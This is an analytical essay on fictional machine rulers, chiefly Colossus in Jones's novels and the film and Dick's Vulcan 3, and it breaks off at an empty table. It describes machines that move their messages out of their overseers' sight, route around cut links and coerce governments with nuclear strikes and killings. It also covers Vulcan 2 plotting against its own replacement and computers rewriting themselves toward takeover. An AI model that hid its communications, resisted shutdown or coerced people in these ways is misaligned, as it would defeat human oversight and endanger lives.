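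The exchange starts with the multiplication table, about 27 minutes into the film according to *Colossus*, a page in Polster and Ross's collection of mathematics scenes in films. Grauber phones to ask whether this is a colossal sense of humour, and Forbin tells him that it will get more interesting when Colossus starts dividing. Grauber also reports that Guardian's layout resembles that of Colossus, except that the Soviets have not built it in one place. Forbin guesses that Colossus is sending Guardian back to school, which will make the Russians furious.

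Multiplication is a sensible place to begin. Hostile countries built the two machines in secret, and the machines share no language, but two times one is two in both. Once they agree on signs for numbers, they can use those to define other signs. The Dutch mathematician Hans Freudenthal had used the same method in *Lincos* (1960), a language he designed for talking to beings on other planets. But multiplication looks childish, so the machines seem slow to anyone watching, and the joking in the control room shows how much less wary everyone has become.

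In less than an hour the machines reach calculus, in a form that Forbin's mathematicians do not recognise. One of the staff compares it to five years at Caltech in fifteen seconds. Forbin admits that the newest page is far beyond him. His colleague Fisher says that it is beyond the knowledge of any human being. Forbin disagrees, saying that the staff can analyse the printout in detail later and that it "might very well become new knowledge for mankind".

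Forbin is right in principle, because the machines built their language up from arithmetic in full view and a reader with the complete record could follow every step. But the machines communicate too fast for anyone to keep up. If the joke about Caltech were literally accurate, one minute of transmission would hold twenty years of study and one hour would hold 1,200. The printout is accurate, but nobody can read it while it still matters, and it lets Forbin believe he is supervising the conversation when he is only storing it.

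Forbin also has a good reason to let it continue. After a few hours of reading, his team has found a new statement about gravitation and a confirmation of Eddington's theory of the expanding universe. He tells the President that science seems to be advancing hundreds of years in seconds.

In the film, the two computers then synchronise on a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, that no human can interpret. In the novel, the machines exchange new theories too fast for either side to monitor, so speed alone shuts people out. The machines would have reason to change protocol even if they had nothing to hide. Two parties who have defined many terms together can save time by replacing long statements with short signs, which would look like noise to an outsider who missed the definitions.

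Research in 2025 and 2026 suggests that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, can hide messages in ordinary-looking text and drift into shorthand that people struggle to follow. Most of this evidence comes from experiments designed to bring out this behaviour.

### Cutting the line

The President approved the link to learn Soviet secrets, but he now wants to end it for fear of losing American ones. While his staff could read the traffic, they could see what Colossus was giving away. Once they cannot, he cannot know whether Guardian has received the positions of every American missile. The Soviet leader has the same problem, and the two men agree to disconnect the machines. The worry in the novel is also military secrecy.

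The scientists object, and their leaders overrule them. In the film, Guardian's designer, Dr Kuprin, then tells Forbin that cutting the lines "could be very dangerous". Forbin agrees and says they must hope the two machines are not too disappointed. Until then, each government has thought of its computer as its own and the other computer as the threat. Forbin and Kuprin are the first to treat the two computers as a party with interests different from those of both governments.

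Colossus responds at first by testing one connection after another, which the film shows as lines lighting up and going dark on a wall map. Forbin tells the President that it is trying to find an alternate route. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Routing Board* (2019) points out that the scene makes poor technical sense, since the easiest way to isolate one point in a network is to cut the few lines that touch it, which ought to leave Colossus unable to reach halfway round the world. To explain the scene, the website suggests that the government has left Colossus the telephone, radio and telegraph connections it still needs for its defence duties.

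If that is right, the government can't isolate Colossus without also blinding it. The idea behind the map was recent. In the early 1960s Paul Baran, at the RAND Corporation, worked on a network meant to survive a nuclear attack by breaking messages into pieces and routing them around damage. Donald Davies, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, independently arrived at a similar idea in 1965. Such a network could also route around links that its owner had cut. When Colossus finds no route, it demands the link back and fires a missile when refused.

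The governments could have refused with the least harm before they opened the link, but their only evidence of danger then was a speed reading and an odd message. By the time they could no longer read the traffic, the evidence was much stronger, but refusing could lead to the destruction of a city.

### What Dill keeps from Vulcan 3

Forbin's government might conclude that it should have told its machine less. In Dick's 1960 novel, Jason Dill tries this by giving Vulcan 3 the data it needs to run the world but omitting all mention of the Healers.

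By law Vulcan 3 decides all matters of high policy, so Unity can have no policy towards the Healers while Dill hides them from the computer. The directors, who can reach Vulcan 3 only by sending request forms to Dill, wait for instructions that never come. Meanwhile the Healers' supporters kill a young Unity agent who is watching one of their rallies. William Barris, the director for North America, has to write to the dead man's widow. When he asks headquarters for information, it refuses on a technicality, and he begins to suspect that Dill is deliberately cutting the other directors off.

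In the novel, Vulcan 3 can "deduce, from general historic principles, the social conflicts developing in the contemporary world". It tells Dill that the lower classes are dissatisfied, that people with few possessions care more about gain than about security, and that to them society is "an arena of adventure". Anyone with this theory would expect to find a movement against the government. Dill breaks into a sweat. He had assumed that a computer does what people do, only faster, and he now thinks he is dealing with a mind greater than that of any group of men.

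The reader's review at The World Dick Made gives the other half of the inference, which is that the absence of the Healers from otherwise full data gives them away. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Vulcan 3's historical principles make it 98 per cent certain that a society like Unity's contains a protest movement. Suppose it also puts the chance that Dill would conceal one at 5 per cent, and that otherwise he would certainly report it. If Dill's reports mention no movement, either none exists, which had a probability of 2 per cent, or one exists and Dill is hiding it, which had a probability of 0.98 × 0.05, or 4.9 per cent. The second possibility now accounts for 4.9 parts in 6.9, so the clean reports have raised the probability that Dill is hiding a movement from 4.9 to about 71 per cent.

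The better Vulcan 3 understands society, the faster Dill's method fails. He might have done better to report a small, harmless movement, but that lie would have to fit everything else the computer knows, and Vulcan 3 needs to know a great deal in order to govern. Riots and dead agents leave traces in budgets, transport and staffing. To remove them all, Dill would have to withhold the information that makes the computer useful.

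Vulcan 3 then stops relying on Dill and builds the hammers, flying machines that the novel first describes as "mobile data-collecting units". Dill controls what people tell Vulcan 3 but not what it can manufacture, so he cannot stop it from gathering information itself. He unknowingly meets one of the machines as he leaves a private visit to Vulcan 2. The only bulb in a dusty corridor goes out, and he hears a dry rustling, glimpses something like eyes, and wonders whether a bat or a bird has come down in the lift.

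The hammer could have learned there that Dill is secretly consulting the old computer, Vulcan 2, which is worse for him than anything about the Healers. Vulcan 3 soon destroys Vulcan 2. Barris later reasons that they should act on "the most pessimistic premise" and assume that Vulcan 3 has worked out the whole situation, since it has identified first Vulcan 2 and then the Healers' leader, Father Fields, as its enemies. Because it has identified enemies, Vulcan 3 also uses the hammers as weapons.

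### Vulcan 2's assessment

Vulcan 2 had advised Dill to keep the Healers out of its successor's data. According to The World Dick Made, it reasoned that the successor was complex enough to be effectively alive and, on learning of the Healers, would defend itself as any living thing would under threat. Unity had given the successor nearly unlimited resources to do so.

Vulcan 2's reasoning appears in more detail about two-thirds of the way through the novel, after the computer has been wrecked and Barris has shipped its remains to New York, hoping that his engineers can repair it. Vulcan 2 had found "cognitive faculties operating on a value level" in the newer Vulcan 3, which it took as a sign of a personality that had widened beyond the strictly logical. It concluded that Vulcan 3 differed essentially in its "manipulation of nonrational values of an ultimate kind", and that it was "in essence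 alive".

An ultimate value is something a person wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Such values are nonrational in the sense that logic can show how to reach an end but can't choose the end, a point usually associated with the Scottish philosopher David Hume. Vulcan 1 and Vulcan 2 took their ends from people and worked out the means. Vulcan 2 claims that Vulcan 3 works on the ends as well.

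The word "manipulation" allows two readings. Vulcan 3 may have acquired ultimate values of its own, or it may have learned to reason about the values that people hold. Kanjing He leans towards the second and treats the passage as evidence of social understanding. That would explain how Vulcan 3 could predict a revolt from poor people's ambitions, but not why it would mind the revolt. The plot needs both readings, though the first makes better sense of Vulcan 2's conclusion that its successor is alive.

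The claim that Vulcan 3 has a survival drive is separate and has a weaker basis. The novel later says that Vulcan 2 knew of this danger "on a theoretical level" and deduced "from the nature of Vulcan 3" that the computer would show inclinations similar to those of a living organism. Vulcan 2 had not seen Vulcan 3 defend itself when it gave its warning. A later section discusses whether such a drive departs from Vulcan 3's orders or results from them.

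Vulcan 2 also had a stake in its prediction. It feared that Vulcan 3 would supersede it, and it had secretly founded the Healers to overthrow the newer computer. It was acting on a survival drive of its own. Vulcan 2 correctly predicted how Vulcan 3 would treat a threat, but the prediction was partly self-fulfilling, because Vulcan 3 was facing a real conspiracy that Vulcan 2 had started. Vulcan 2 seems to have overlooked the possibility that Vulcan 3 would notice that information was being withheld from it.

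### The panopticon reading

In the 1780s the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison called the panopticon. Its cells stand in a ring around a central tower, where an inspector can see into every cell but the prisoners can't see him. Because any prisoner might be watched at any moment, all of them have to behave as if they were. In 2008 a reviewer at The World Dick Made called Unity a "paranoid panopticon", and in a 2025 article Kanjing He developed the comparison into a full argument.

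The analysis borrows five features that the scholar Harry Strub drew from Bentham and applied to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Vulcan 3 is the impartial inspector. Its punishments are certain, it observes people covertly through the hammers, and it is invisibly present everywhere. Society forms a hierarchy beneath it, with Dill second and, at the bottom, people who may not even fill in a request form. The analysis adds a sixth feature, ideological control, because Unity's schools teach children the history of the Vulcan computers to give them the right attitudes.

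The school scenes support this reading best. When nine-year-old Marion Fields asks Dill whether he is ashamed to let a machine tell him what to do, her teacher, Mrs Parker, freezes. She imagines losing her job and having to sign a request for therapy, or undergoing "voluntary rehabilitation". Nobody has threatened her, but she has absorbed the discipline so thoroughly that she imagines the threat herself, which is the effect Bentham wanted. However, she fears Unity's officials, one of whom is standing in her classroom, and knows nothing of any hammer.

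The main weakness of the comparison is that people in the novel are unaware of the hammers. He stresses this as a point of resemblance, but Bentham's prisoners behave because they can see the tower and know what it is for. A watcher whose existence nobody suspects can't make anyone behave. Dill takes one of the hammers for a bat and goes on consulting Vulcan 2. The hammers work as spies, catching people who have not changed their behaviour because they don't know they are being watched.

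Vulcan 3 is not present everywhere. Barris's remark about completing the picture is an assumption he makes because it is the safest one, and for much of the novel Vulcan 3 knows less about the Healers than an ordinary schoolchild. Punishment is not certain either while the Healers hold rallies and Unity has no policy on them. One explanation for this calm is that the Healers oppose the social hierarchy more than the computer itself, but the novel gives a simpler one, which is that Dill has kept the news from Vulcan 3. In his letter to the widow, Barris writes that he is not like Vulcan 3 and can't ignore so many deaths. On one reading, the letter contrasts human feeling with a machine without ethics, but at that point nobody has told Vulcan 3 that anyone has died.

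The situation in Dick's novel is close to the reverse of Bentham's prison. Vulcan 3 is like an inspector who depends on a single guard for his view of the cells, and Dill, the guard, has decided to lie. To prevent abuse, Bentham wanted his prison open to visitors so that the public could watch the inspector. Unity's law keeps everyone but Dill away from Vulcan 3, so nobody can check either of them.

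### Good's ultraintelligent machine

While Jones was imagining Colossus, the mathematician I. J. Good was writing about machines that outgrow their makers. Good had worked with the real Colossus computers as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the war. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never have to invent anything after the first such machine, so long as it was docile enough to explain how they could control it.

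Good found it curious that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, which he thought was sometimes worth taking seriously. He mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He thought this would not be a great obstacle, since the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. Dick's Vulcan 2 similarly works against its own replacement.

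Colossus reaches something like Good's explosion by a different route, and the film skips the parts Good tried to explain. Colossus becomes about 170 times faster soon after its activation, on the hardware its makers gave it. Fehlinger infers that it must be rewriting its own software. This is possible, since a good programmer can make a clumsy program run hundreds of times faster, but the film neither shows the rewriting nor explains why Forbin's experts left so much room for improvement.

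Speed alone would not explain all the discoveries. A faster machine can work through the consequences of known mathematics sooner, which might produce the strange calculus, but confirming that the universe is expanding also requires observations of distant galaxies. Colossus may have had some on file, but no character asks whether it did.

In the film, the machine designs a better machine at the end, whereas Good made this the first step. Colossus sends out its design for a larger system only after it has taken control, and people will need five and a half years to build it. Jones's novel follows the same order. Both stories therefore end before the larger system is running, when Colossus is already beyond human science but most of the intelligence explosion is still to come.

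Good also expected his machine to learn much as a child does, through reward and correction from an instructor. It would have to be fluent in ordinary language so that the instructor could teach it quickly and later learn quickly from it. Colossus teaches Guardian, which catches up within hours, while Colossus's makers get a printout. Forbin, like Good, expects people to learn from the machine when he speaks of new knowledge for mankind, but he has not arranged for anyone to receive that knowledge.

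An earlier paper, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), states the condition for a good outcome more plainly. Good wrote that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". He did not say how to do this or how to tell whether it had worked. Asking the machine is a poor test, because a docile machine and a deceitful one could give the same answer. In Jones's novel, Forbin's certificate to the President relies on such a test.

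## How the machine enforces its rule and how people resist

In Jones's novel and Sargent's film, Colossus has no soldiers of its own. It rules because it can destroy a city and people have seen that it will, so soldiers and policemen who hate it carry out its orders. Vulcan 3, in Dick's 1960 novel, builds its own killing machines but also depends on officials, and enough of them desert it to bring it down.

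### The missile exchange

When the two governments in the film cut the line between Colossus and Guardian, both computers demand it back. The Americans argue that Colossus has to learn that "man is the master". They also argue, in a line transcribed by Sci-Fi Film Fiesta, that "if we give way now, it will be ten times, twenty times harder" to stand firm later. The President and the Soviet leader send a joint refusal. Colossus replies "Action will be taken" without saying what the action will be. It then launches a missile at the Sayan-Sibirsk oil complex in Siberia, and Guardian launches one at an air force base in Texas.

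The leaders hurriedly restore the line. Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas, but the American missile gets through and destroys the oil field and a nearby town. Washington tells the press that a test missile veered off course and self-destructed, and Moscow blames a large meteorite. According to Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek (2024), a film blog, the Soviet leader does not retaliate because he knows that no human intended the attack. Guardian controls his missiles, so he could hardly have retaliated anyway. The cover stories also keep both publics from learning that their governments have given in to a machine, until Colossus tells them.

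In Jones's novel, Colossus fires first and Guardian responds with a missile aimed at Texas. Neither computer will intercept the incoming missile until the line between them is open again. The leaders submit and the machines destroy both missiles before they reach their targets, but the explosions still kill thousands of people. The President's principal private aide, Prytzkammer, dies of fright during the wait. In the film, the leaders give in too late to save a town.

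### Why the threat works

In *Evil AI @ The Movies*, the artificial intelligence researcher David Pynadath reduces Colossus's method to a single rule: "If X does not give me Y, then nuke X." He jokes that with nuclear weapons Colossus could have done as well without its superior intelligence. That is about right for the missile exchange, but Colossus needs its intelligence later, when people start working against it in secret.

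An example with invented numbers shows why the rule works. Suppose the leaders lose 1, in secrets and pride, if they reconnect the line, and 100 if they refuse and a missile lands. The analysis starts with what the machine would do if they refused. It would fire, because it loses nothing it counts by firing and may get the line back. The leaders can work this out, so they are choosing between losing 1 and losing 100, and they should reconnect.

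A human leader who made the same threat would be less believable. He would expect retaliation and have to live with the deaths, so an opponent might guess that he would back down. In the world broadcast that TCM's *The Forbin Project* quotes at length, Colossus admits that it has destroyed thousands of people but says this will prevent the death of millions. By that count, firing kills about a thousandth as many people as the machine expects to save, so its threat is still believable.

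The leaders' first refusal to reconnect can be explained by their uncertainty about what the machine would do. If they put the chance of a launch at *p*, refusing had an expected loss of 100 × *p*, against 1 for reconnecting, so it was the better choice only if *p* was below 1 per cent. But they also believed that giving way would make every later stand much harder. If this fear raised the loss from reconnecting to 20, refusing made sense at any probability below 20 per cent. People who thought of Colossus as a faulty appliance or a disobedient child could easily have believed, wrongly, that a launch was less likely than that.

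The launch removes the leaders' doubt about whether Colossus will fire. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), published the same year as Jones's novel, Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to stop an opponent from acting, from "compellence," which aims to make him act. Unlike a threat meant to deter, which can sit unused for decades, a threat meant to compel usually needs a deadline. Schelling thought the surest way to supply one was to begin the punishment and stop when the opponent complied. The missile works this way, because the machines will intercept it only after the line is open, and each minute the leaders spend arguing brings it closer.

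The fear about later stands was also correct. After the line, Colossus demands a man's death, then cameras in Forbin's home, then new targets for the missiles, then an island. Each demand does less harm than the loss of a city. If losing a city counts as 100 and each of ten demands counts as 15, giving in looks worse, with a total loss of 150. But refusing would limit the loss to 100 only if the machine stopped after one missile, and a machine with thousands of missiles has no reason to stop. The leaders can escape only by disabling the warheads.

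### Kuprin's death and Forbin's captivity

Forbin first tries to talk to the one person who knows as much about Guardian as he knows about Colossus. In the film he flies to Rome to meet Dr Kuprin, but just after Forbin gets out of his helicopter, policemen shoot Kuprin in front of him. Colossus and Guardian had learned of the meeting and threatened to fire on Moscow unless Soviet agents killed Kuprin at once. When Forbin asks why, Colossus answers that Forbin's presence makes Kuprin redundant. Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek adds that the machine also considers Kuprin an unnecessary security risk.

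In Jones's novel the two scientists, Forbin and Academician Kupri, do have time to agree on a plan to disable both countries' weapons. Guardian then has Soviet agents execute and behead Kupri for working against the machines, and orders the deaths of other Guardian scientists. It makes sense for the machines to keep one expert, because they need somebody to pass on their orders and build what they design. Dellinger describes Forbin as the spokesman of Colossus under virtual house arrest. A second expert would add little and would give Forbin somebody to plot with.

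The policemen in the film have no quarrel with Kuprin. Whoever orders them to kill him can tell himself that refusing would kill many more people, and he is probably right. The same is true of every guard and clerk who later obeys Colossus. Colossus can do without a police force of its own because none of them has to believe in its rule.

Before Colossus finishes installing cameras in Forbin's home, he holds one last unwatched meeting with his staff, outdoors in the hills near Los Angeles, and proposes that Cleo Markham pretend to be his mistress. In his apartment, he and Colossus then go through his daily routine, including meals, exercise, the bathroom and the recipe for a martini. When Forbin mentions a mistress, Colossus asks how many nights a week he requires sex. He answers "Every night," but settles for four after Colossus says that it asked what he requires, not what he wants.

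In this comic scene, Colossus has no notion of dignity and treats privacy as a bodily need like sleep, to be supplied in the necessary quantity. The only gap in its surveillance is therefore one it has allowed. Forbin and Markham must undress in front of the camera, and Colossus then turns it off as agreed. For a few hours on four evenings a week, Markham can carry messages between Forbin and the rest of the team. Their pretended affair becomes real in both the novel and the film.

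### The overload and the false triggers

Forbin reasons that Colossus's power comes only from its missiles, so it could not enforce its orders if they were disabled. In the film he proposes that American and Soviet crews replace the detonation triggers with identical-looking fakes, and the two governments draw up a three-year plan to do so. His programmers want a faster solution, and one suggests feeding Colossus a modified version of an ordinary test program, which they hope will overload and disable it.

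The machine then seems to help them. It announces in its new voice that it and Guardian have become one system, and it orders both governments to aim their missiles at the countries it does not yet control. Retargeting gives crews a reason to open missiles across both countries, so they can swap triggers much faster than planned. Forbin's team celebrate, and the first swap appears to go unnoticed.

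Whether such a plan is worth trying depends on *p*, the chance that the saboteurs stay undetected. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that freeing the world from Colossus has a value of 300 and the reprisals that follow discovery have a value of −100. The plan's expected value is then 300 × *p* − 100 × (1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is greater than 100/(300 + 100), or 25 per cent. That threshold is low enough to explain why sensible people would take the risk.

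But the 25 per cent applies to the whole plan, so the risk at each step has to be small. To have a one-in-four chance of lasting three years undetected, the saboteurs must keep the risk of discovery below about 3.8 per cent a month. They also have to swap a great many triggers. The United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles by the late 1960s, and with a thousand swaps, the risk of discovery on each one can be no more than about one in 700.

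Replacing the missiles' triggers with fakes gives little protection until the work is almost complete. Colossus needs only a few live warheads, and nobody outside the plot knows which ones it will pick. If a nuclear strike counts as a loss of 100, and giving way over something as small as the telephone line counts as 1, then refusing a demand when nine triggers in ten were fakes would still bring an average loss of 10. On this scale, the leaders could not safely refuse until more than 99 per cent of the missiles were harmless. Colossus would also discover the sabotage if it fired a single dud.

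The saboteurs have no good way to tell whether their plan is working. Suppose they think there is an even chance that Colossus can see the swaps, and that if it can, it would keep quiet about any given swap nine times out of ten in order to learn who was involved. One swap without a reprisal then lowers the probability that it is watching from 50 per cent to 47. Forbin's people take the silence as good news, but it is very weak evidence that the swaps have gone unseen.

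The overload fails first. Colossus detects the altered program at once and threatens retaliation, and guards shoot the programmers responsible (two, according to TCM) outside Forbin's window while he watches. Colossus orders the guards to leave the bodies there for 24 hours and then cremate them, and it names the programmers' replacements. The overload might have been worth trying alone if it had a decent chance of working, but it was a poor choice while the slower plan was still in progress, because an attack on the computer gives it reason to look more closely at the missiles.

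Jones's novel also includes the warhead plan, carried out under cover of routine maintenance. Blake, a mathematician, leads the programming office's efforts to stop the machine. Fisher, the Soviet spy on the staff, breaks down under the strain. In both versions Forbin keeps his conversations with Markham private, but the physical work exposes the plot, since it has to be done at the machine's own terminals and weapons.

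### The broadcast and the last word

In the film, Colossus has the governments arrange a worldwide broadcast, in which it calls itself the voice of World Control and offers "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death". It reveals that it has known about the false triggers for some time. It then detonates two warheads in their silos, one in each country, to teach people that it does not tolerate interference. The explosions kill thousands, including the crews who were changing the triggers.

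This uses force more efficiently than the first missiles did. By exploding the warheads where the crews had been working, Colossus shows that it can see into a silo, which the saboteurs had assumed it could not do. Anyone who considers sabotage afterwards will put the chance of staying undetected much lower than 25 per cent. The broadcast also ends the secrecy the governments had kept on the machine's behalf.

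Jones arranges these events differently. Colossus has already announced its rule of the world and told Forbin to build a greater computer on the Isle of Wight, whose residents will have to leave. Forbin is arguing with it about its plans for improving mankind when he learns of a nuclear explosion in an American silo, where Colossus has detonated the warhead that had been tampered with. As further punishment, it destroys Los Angeles with a Soviet missile. Forbin asks it to kill him.

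The novel's reprisal is much larger than the film's, so saboteurs need a better chance of staying undetected. If discovery means a loss of 900 instead of 100, that chance has to exceed 900/(300 + 900), or 75 per cent. A machine that cannot detect every act of sabotage can get the same obedience by punishing those it does detect more heavily. The dead in the film include crews who were part of the plan, whereas most of those in the novel are citizens of Los Angeles who have never heard of it.

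After the broadcast in the film, Colossus sends out its plans for the larger complex on Crete and speaks to Forbin in front of his defeated staff. It promises to end famine, overpopulation and disease. It tells him that freedom is an illusion, that people will lose only "the emotion of pride", and that being ruled by a machine hurts pride less than being ruled by other humans. It expects people to defend it out of self-interest and, in time, to love it. Forbin answers "Never!" and the film ends.

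Forbin answers "Never!", and the last line of Jones's novel repeats the word with a question mark. His answer is partly a prediction about himself, made just after he has asked to die. Colossus bases its prediction on time, habit and people getting fed, and the question mark leaves open the possibility that Colossus is right. Dellinger's summary of the trilogy omits the question and reports a flat refusal, which makes the novel's ending sound like the film's.

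Both endings have drawn criticism. Dave Kehr of the *Chicago Reader* admired the film's screenplay but thought it had no effective ending. The reviewer at Speculiction (2026) found the novel's close so forced and abrupt that he wondered at first whether it was an ending at all. He then decided that Jones had followed his idea to its logical conclusion, and that his own years of reading had led him to expect something else. The plot supports that judgment. The machine is watchful, its threat is credible and its reprisal can destroy a city, so a last-minute rescue would have needed a flaw that Jones had not put there.

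### Vulcan 3 and the directors

Dick did write a rescue, and he gives his human characters several advantages that Forbin lacks. In the 1960 novel, the open conflict starts when Vulcan 3 attacks the older computer, Vulcan 2. The attack at first looks like terrorism, and the Healers are the obvious suspects. By eight the next morning, Barris's people have crated Vulcan 2's remains, and at nine a commercial transport takes off for New York with the crates.

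Barris already suspects Dill, and Dill has a letter that mentions Barris's earlier contact with the Healers. They settle their differences and go together to a special meeting of the directors in Geneva, where Dill's colleagues charge him with treason because he kept news of the Healers from Vulcan 3. Dill did break the law, to prevent the mass execution that Vulcan 2 had predicted. The meeting turns into a brawl, and Dill dies in it.

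By now the hammers, which began as spies, are killing people. Barris compares them to wasps. He says they track people down "one by one", but only those who get in their way, and they do it "because we are there". He concludes that to Vulcan 3 "we are objects, not people". Kanjing He quotes these lines as evidence of the machine's contempt for humanity and desire for power. They fit indifference at least as well, since wasps don't sting people out of contempt.

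Some directors stay loyal to Vulcan 3, and others join the movement their organisation had been fighting. The loyal side accuses Barris of betraying Unity, and he loses his post. He escapes to New York, meets Father Fields, and plans a raid on the fortress with three fast military cruisers and a hundred picked men. He expects the first ten minutes inside to decide the outcome. Fields is more cheerful and says that if they move fast enough, the job will be "like poking at some old rotten fruit with a stick". A swarm of hammers meets the cruisers, but the attackers fight their way down to the lowest level, and Barris destroys Vulcan 3 with a bomb.

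### Why the revolt succeeds

The rebels win partly because Unity's administration is divided. Vulcan 3 governs through eleven directors, each with staff and eventually ships and soldiers, so a director who changes sides can bring those forces with him. Colossus also rules through officials, but if a general in Jones's novel defected, the missiles would still threaten him and his troops would be no use to the rebels.

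The kind of threat each machine makes explains much of the difference. Colossus offers a bargain, "Obey me and live", and most people who obey do live. Vulcan 3's hammers kill whoever is in the way, and nobody can be sure what counts as being in the way, so obeying gives little protection. A frightened official may decide that he is no worse off fighting. Schelling argued that a threat needs a promise not to punish the other side if it complies, and Vulcan 3 seems to offer no such promise.

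Dick's rebels also have less to lose if they fail. If the raid goes wrong, the hammers kill a hundred volunteers and probably the other conspirators. If that loss is 10 and the value of success is still 300, the raid is worth trying when its chance of success is above 10/(300 + 10), or about 3 per cent. Forbin would have needed 25 per cent with the film's reprisals and 75 per cent with the novel's. Barris can reasonably attack with a slim chance of success, and his chance is better than slim because a determined group can reach the machine, whereas the defences of Colossus keep everyone out.

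Vulcan 2 also helps the rebels a good deal. The old computer secretly founded the Healers, so a movement with a leader and supporters already exists when the directors finally see the danger. Vulcan 2 also persuaded Dill to keep the movement out of the data, which delayed Vulcan 3's response, and Barris learns what he is dealing with from its surviving report. The Healers have had years to organize, or at least long enough to fill public rallies, while Forbin has to begin his resistance after the takeover, with a handful of colleagues and four evenings a week.

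The novel supports only a narrow hope, that a revolt can succeed if it starts early and the ruler has not yet blocked every way to reach it. Barris is brave and quick, but the revolt he joins was planned by a machine that feared its successor, and he reaches Vulcan 3 while its rule is still new and its officials are still arguing. It is therefore hard to agree with He, who reads the destruction of Vulcan 3 as a sign that resistance to an AI takeover is not futile and credits Barris with showing what human beings can do.

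Dick had called the magazine story's ending "terrible", but the novel's ending also drew criticism. His biographer Lawrence Sutin called it "a scene that defines anticlimax", according to Fantasy Literature's *Vulcan's Hammer by Philip K. Dick*. The reviewer is kinder, calling it "a tad rushed", but says Dick struggles to convey a three-way battle and complains that the descriptions of the computer, its bunker and its location are vague.

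The attack on Vulcan 3 is hard to believe mainly because Dick is vague about the computer's defenses. In Jones's novel, Forbin lists the reasons nobody can get at Colossus. Dick puts Vulcan 3 at the bottom of a fortress but doesn't say what the attackers have to get past, so readers can't judge whether a hundred men should be able to do it. Vulcan 3 has also deduced from general principles that a revolutionary movement exists and has identified Father Fields as an enemy, so it should have foreseen a raid on its own building. Dick makes the revolt believable by preparing it carefully, with Dill's silence, the old computer's plot and the quarrels among the directors. But the victory depends on Vulcan 3 being less clever in the last chapters than in the middle ones.

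### How Colossus falls

Jones's sequel, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), is set five years later. The new machine on the Isle of Wight has abolished war and poverty, and people who miss national rivalry can watch replica First World War battleships fight each other at sea. The Sect, a growing movement that worships Colossus as a god, has secret police and beheads people for acting against it. Forbin is Colossus's Director of Staff and lives on the island with Cleo Markham, now his wife, and their son. He despises the worshippers but has come to accept Colossus.

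Colossus has also begun to study human emotion by experiment. In one experiment, which Dellinger describes, it tests whether an artist will give his life to save the *Mona Lisa*, and he does. This is a new kind of cruelty, because the machines in the first novel kill to enforce their demands or to remove people they no longer need, while the artist dies to satisfy Colossus's curiosity about him.

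Cleo secretly belongs to the Fellowship, a group led by Blake that wants to destroy Colossus. On a beach she receives a radio message from Mars offering to help. The senders ask for a circuit diagram of one of the computer's input terminals and a sample of its input data. Blake, as Director of Input, can get both. But the Sect soon arrests Cleo, and Colossus sentences her to three months at an "Emotional Study Center" on Tahiti, for an experiment modelled on the Roman legend of the rape of the Sabine women.

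Her arrest turns Forbin against Colossus. Blake is under suspicion and cannot travel, so Forbin goes in disguise to Newfoundland and then to Central Park in New York, where the Martians send him a mathematical problem that he cannot understand. He smuggles it to Blake, who enters it into the computer while Forbin keeps Colossus talking. Colossus begins to make mistakes in its speech. It tries to warn Forbin about a danger from space that it was preparing for, but breaks down before it can finish.

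As in the film's overload, people who work at the machine's terminals give it something harmful disguised as ordinary input, but this time the attempt succeeds. The Martians, who understand computation far better than Forbin's programmers did, design the problem, and the man Colossus trusts most delivers it. In Jones's book, as in Dick's, people overthrow their ruler only with help from another nonhuman mind. Like Vulcan 2, the Martians have their own reasons for helping.

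After Colossus falls, Blake immediately tries to take its place and uses the automated battle fleets to threaten the world's capitals. Forbin tells him about the warning, and the two men ask for reports of anything unusual in the sky. Two objects have left the orbit of Mars and are heading for Earth. At the end of the book, Forbin receives a radio message that the Martians are coming and that he must not restart Colossus.

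The conspirators worried about being discovered but wrongly assumed that destroying Colossus would be worthwhile. Colossus was Earth's only defence against a threat from Mars, so success would leave them worse off, however likely they were to stay undetected. They could not have known this, because Colossus had kept the threat secret, so it could not expect them to count its protection in its favour.

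In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), the Martians turn out to be Mars's two moons, Phobos and Deimos, which are living beings and arrive as large black spheres. They want half the oxygen in Earth's atmosphere as a shield against radiation from the Crab Nebula, and taking it will kill nearly a quarter of humanity. They switch some parts of Colossus back on to manage society while people build the oxygen collector. Forbin, who no longer has a Colossus to speak for, holds the world government together by bluff. A five-minute test of the collector devastates part of England.

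Blake and a small team then break into the mountain in Colorado and restart the original Colossus, unused since the new one replaced it, hoping that it will fight. Once it has the facts, it concludes that the oxygen should go to Mars, because the Sun will one day engulf the Earth and people will need somewhere else to live. It is willing to sacrifice a quarter of the people now alive for the sake of humanity's survival billions of years from now.

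Without waiting for a better offer, Forbin takes command of the old battleships from the war games and wrecks the collector with their guns, but dies in the attack. By then Colossus has regained control of enough nuclear weapons to bargain with the Martians, and it agrees with them on a smaller collector that will take the oxygen slowly without harming people. This plan may have been possible all along, but the Martians accept it only after Forbin has destroyed the first collector. Colossus buries him and, in Dellinger's account, remains humanity's guardian until people have learned enough to guard themselves.

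## Other machine rulers in fiction of the period

Dick and Jones used a plot that other writers had taken up in the 1940s and that Hollywood was still using in 1983. People give a machine a mandate that hardly anyone would object to, such as keeping them safe, and the machine carries it much further than they meant. An early example is the American writer Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands", published in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*. Robert Sheckley's "Watchbird" appeared in *Galaxy* in February 1953, and Jean-Luc Godard's film *Alphaville* in 1965. In 1966, the year of Jones's novel, the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén published *The Tale of the Big Computer* under the name Olof Johannesson. The *Star Trek* episode "The Return of the Archons" aired on 9 February 1967, Ira Levin's novel *This Perfect Day* came out in 1970, and John Badham's film *WarGames*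 opened in 1983.

| Work | Mandate | Who issued it | What the machine does with it | How the story ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
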